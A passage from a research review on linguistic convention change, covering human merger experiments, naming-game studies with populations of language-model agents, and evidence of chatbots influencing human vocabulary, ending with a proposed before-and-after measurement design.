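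Established speakers elsewhere seem more flexible. A team based mostly at McGill University studied how the meanings of more than 100 words changed in 7.9 million speeches to the US Congress between 1873 and 2010, as Ball describes in *Why we need to be more chill about language change*. PsyPost's *Researchers fed 7.9 million speeches into AI* reports that speakers of all ages took part in these changes, contrary to the long-standing view that language changes mainly as one generation replaces another. But politicians have to follow national debates, whereas a beer reviewer can safely ignore a new abbreviation.

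### Merging two pairs with different codes

An experiment can control what the newcomer and the community each know at the start. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, had pairs of students learn to describe 16 pictures of offices. In each round, a "manager" described eight of the pictures in a set order, and an "employee" picked them out in that order. Both earned more if they finished sooner. They alternated roles for 20 rounds and developed short names for the pictures. One pair started with a long description of three people, their clothes and their computers, and ended with "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching".

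Before the merger, the average time had fallen from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth. Weber and Camerer then merged two pairs. For ten more rounds, the manager from one pair described the pictures to two employees at once, the manager's old partner and a newcomer from the other pair. The table shows the average times in seconds after the merger.

| Round after the merger | Manager's old partner | Newcomer |
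|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 146 |
| 2 | 111 | 143 |
| 3 | 119 | 130 |
| 4 | 79 | 80 |

All 11 merged groups were slower in their first five rounds together than the original pairs had been in their last five. Five groups that had three members from the start were as fast as pairs, so the extra person did not cause the slowdown. Merged groups still averaged 61 seconds in their last five rounds, compared with 52 before the merger. But they were always faster than complete beginners, so some of what they had learned was still useful.

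The original partner knew all the manager's short names but took more than twice as long after the newcomer joined. The manager was now describing pictures for two people, and a description that helped the newcomer could delay the partner. One pair had named a picture "Uday Rao" after a professor it resembled. The newcomer had never heard of him, so the manager had to describe the picture another way. In another group, the newcomer knew a picture by the cupboard at the back and asked whether it had one. The manager didn't know and told the newcomer to just look for the coffee mugs.

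The manager gave up a name in the first case, and the newcomer had to learn one in the second. Weber and Camerer measured completion times, not changes in the descriptions, so their results show that the difference slowed both sides but not which side adapted more. The set-up also favoured the manager's code, because the manager did most of the talking and already shared that code with one of the listeners.

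The students underestimated the problem. Before the merger, they predicted that the merged group would take 69 seconds on average, but it took 86. Of 43 predictions, 33 were too optimistic. Afterwards, newcomers rated their new manager's competence at an average of 4.8 out of 9, compared with 6.7 for their original partner. A crew that makes the same mistake may attribute a robot's different interpretations to incompetence, and so see little reason to reconsider its own.

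These newcomers already had a complete code of their own, while a robot with partial understanding may have only a few wrong interpretations. Weber and Camerer suggest that a recruit with no previous code might learn the manager's code faster, but they didn't test this.

### Established and new conventions among language models

In Ashery and colleagues' main experiment, groups of 24 agents started with empty memories and no established community to join. The agents, all copies of one language model, played the naming game in random pairs, usually choosing from ten names. Each agent remembered its last five games.

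With three of the four models, groups settled on one name within 15 rounds of play across the whole group. This shows how a convention can arise, but all the agents started on equal terms, so none of them was joining an existing community.

A second experiment more closely resembles agents joining an established community. Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one name, then introduced a minority of committed agents that always used another. The table gives the number of committed agents needed to get the rest to switch. The "stronger" name is the one that groups chose more often when no name was yet established.

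| Model | Group size | To overturn the stronger name | To overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Here an established group did meet newcomers, but the newcomers could not learn, so a is 0 in the two-sided update. The formula then implies that even a single newcomer would eventually convert the whole group, but most of these groups resisted until the newcomers were a fairly large minority. In a similar experiment with people, which Ashery and colleagues cite, the threshold was about 25%.

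Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, where they found that agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly chose whatever their partners had recently chosen. An agent that follows this rule and remembers five games will drop the old name only after at least three of its last five partners have used the new one. The chance of this is under 1% if one partner in ten is committed to the new name, 10% if one in four is, and 32% if four in ten are. Each agent that switches then makes others more likely to switch.

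The instructions probably made these groups easier to overturn. They described a game of 100 rounds with one other player, although the partner kept changing, so an agent had no reason to use one name with the newcomers and another with everyone else, as a fitter can. Llama 3.1 groups also abandoned their weaker name with no committed agents present, so newcomers don't always cause the changes that follow their arrival.

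Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's own experiment had no newcomers. In 432 runs, 16 agents started with empty memories and played the naming game, each with three fixed neighbours. Groups with longer memories ended up with more competing names, as did tightly clustered networks, even though about nine in ten games in those networks eventually succeeded. Agents that linked separate clusters coordinated less well because their neighbours used different names. A robot that works with both the day shift and the night shift could be in the same position, unable to match both with one habit.

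The agents in Saab and Abdallah (2026), *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, also all started on equal terms. Groups of ten played for 200 rounds under different rules for choosing partners. When only agents with similar preferences could meet, all ten agreed at the end of 21 of 189 runs. When participants and partners were chosen at random, with the same number of conversations, all ten agreed in 78. Random pairing helped only when agents could remember earlier games. Some groups that mixed different models stayed divided despite frequent contact, although the same models could agree with copies of themselves. A newcomer running a different model from the rest of the community might therefore see its convention often and still not adopt it.

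### The influence of language models on human speech

A chatbot is an unusual newcomer to a human community because it can talk to a large share of the members at once. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment. In more than a million hours of recorded speech, they found that people began to use words typical of ChatGPT more often, even when speaking spontaneously. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared over 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference talks. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both abstracts and talks, though the effect on speech was only beginning.

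The timing makes it likely that the models contributed to these changes, but it doesn't show how. Some speakers may have picked up the words from a chatbot, and others from colleagues or from articles that a chatbot helped write. Some conference talks may also have followed scripts that a model edited. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the full causal effect on human culture is hard to measure.

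Neither study tested how people interpret words, and someone who says "significant" more often may still understand it as before. People may also adapt in ways that word counts don't measure. Gvoždiak (2025) argues in *Pragmatics beyond humans* that research on language models neglects changes in how people communicate, and that users have to build the context a model needs. A person who learns to tell a chatbot things that a colleague would take for granted has adapted to it, but may still talk to colleagues as before.

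### Measuring both sides

An experiment to separate the learner's adaptation from the community's would need to test one learner and one established community before and after they work together. Lian measured both sides, but only in pairs. Weber and Camerer studied a newcomer with an established pair but measured only how fast they worked.

Researchers could let a crew develop its own practices, then test each member privately on the same messages in the same situations. They would ask each member what they would do next, so that the test covered remarks such as "Panel four is loose" as well as names for objects. The learner and the crew would both take the test before the learner joined and again some months later.

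Let L₀ and L₁ be the learner's interpretations before and after, and C₀ and C₁ the community's. Suppose the test has 40 items, each with two possible interpretations, and the learner and community agree on 30 at the start. The table shows how many items would match in four possible outcomes.

| What happened | L₁ and C₁ | L₁ and C₀ | L₀ and C₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner changed on six items | 36 | 36 | 30 |
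| The community changed on six items | 36 | 30 | 36 |
| Each changed on three different items | 36 | 33 | 33 |
| Both changed on all ten disputed items | 30 | 40 | 40 |

The usual measure of convergence covers only the first column of numbers, where the first three outcomes look the same and the last looks as if nobody learned anything. The other two columns distinguish the outcomes. In the last one, the learner adopted all of the community's original interpretations while the community adopted the learner's.

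The researchers would also need crews that no newcomer joins, because a community's language can change by itself. Other crews could receive a newcomer that never adapts, which would show how far members adapt when the newcomer doesn't. Having members talk only to one another after the newcomer leaves would show whether they had changed their language or had just been making allowances for the robot.
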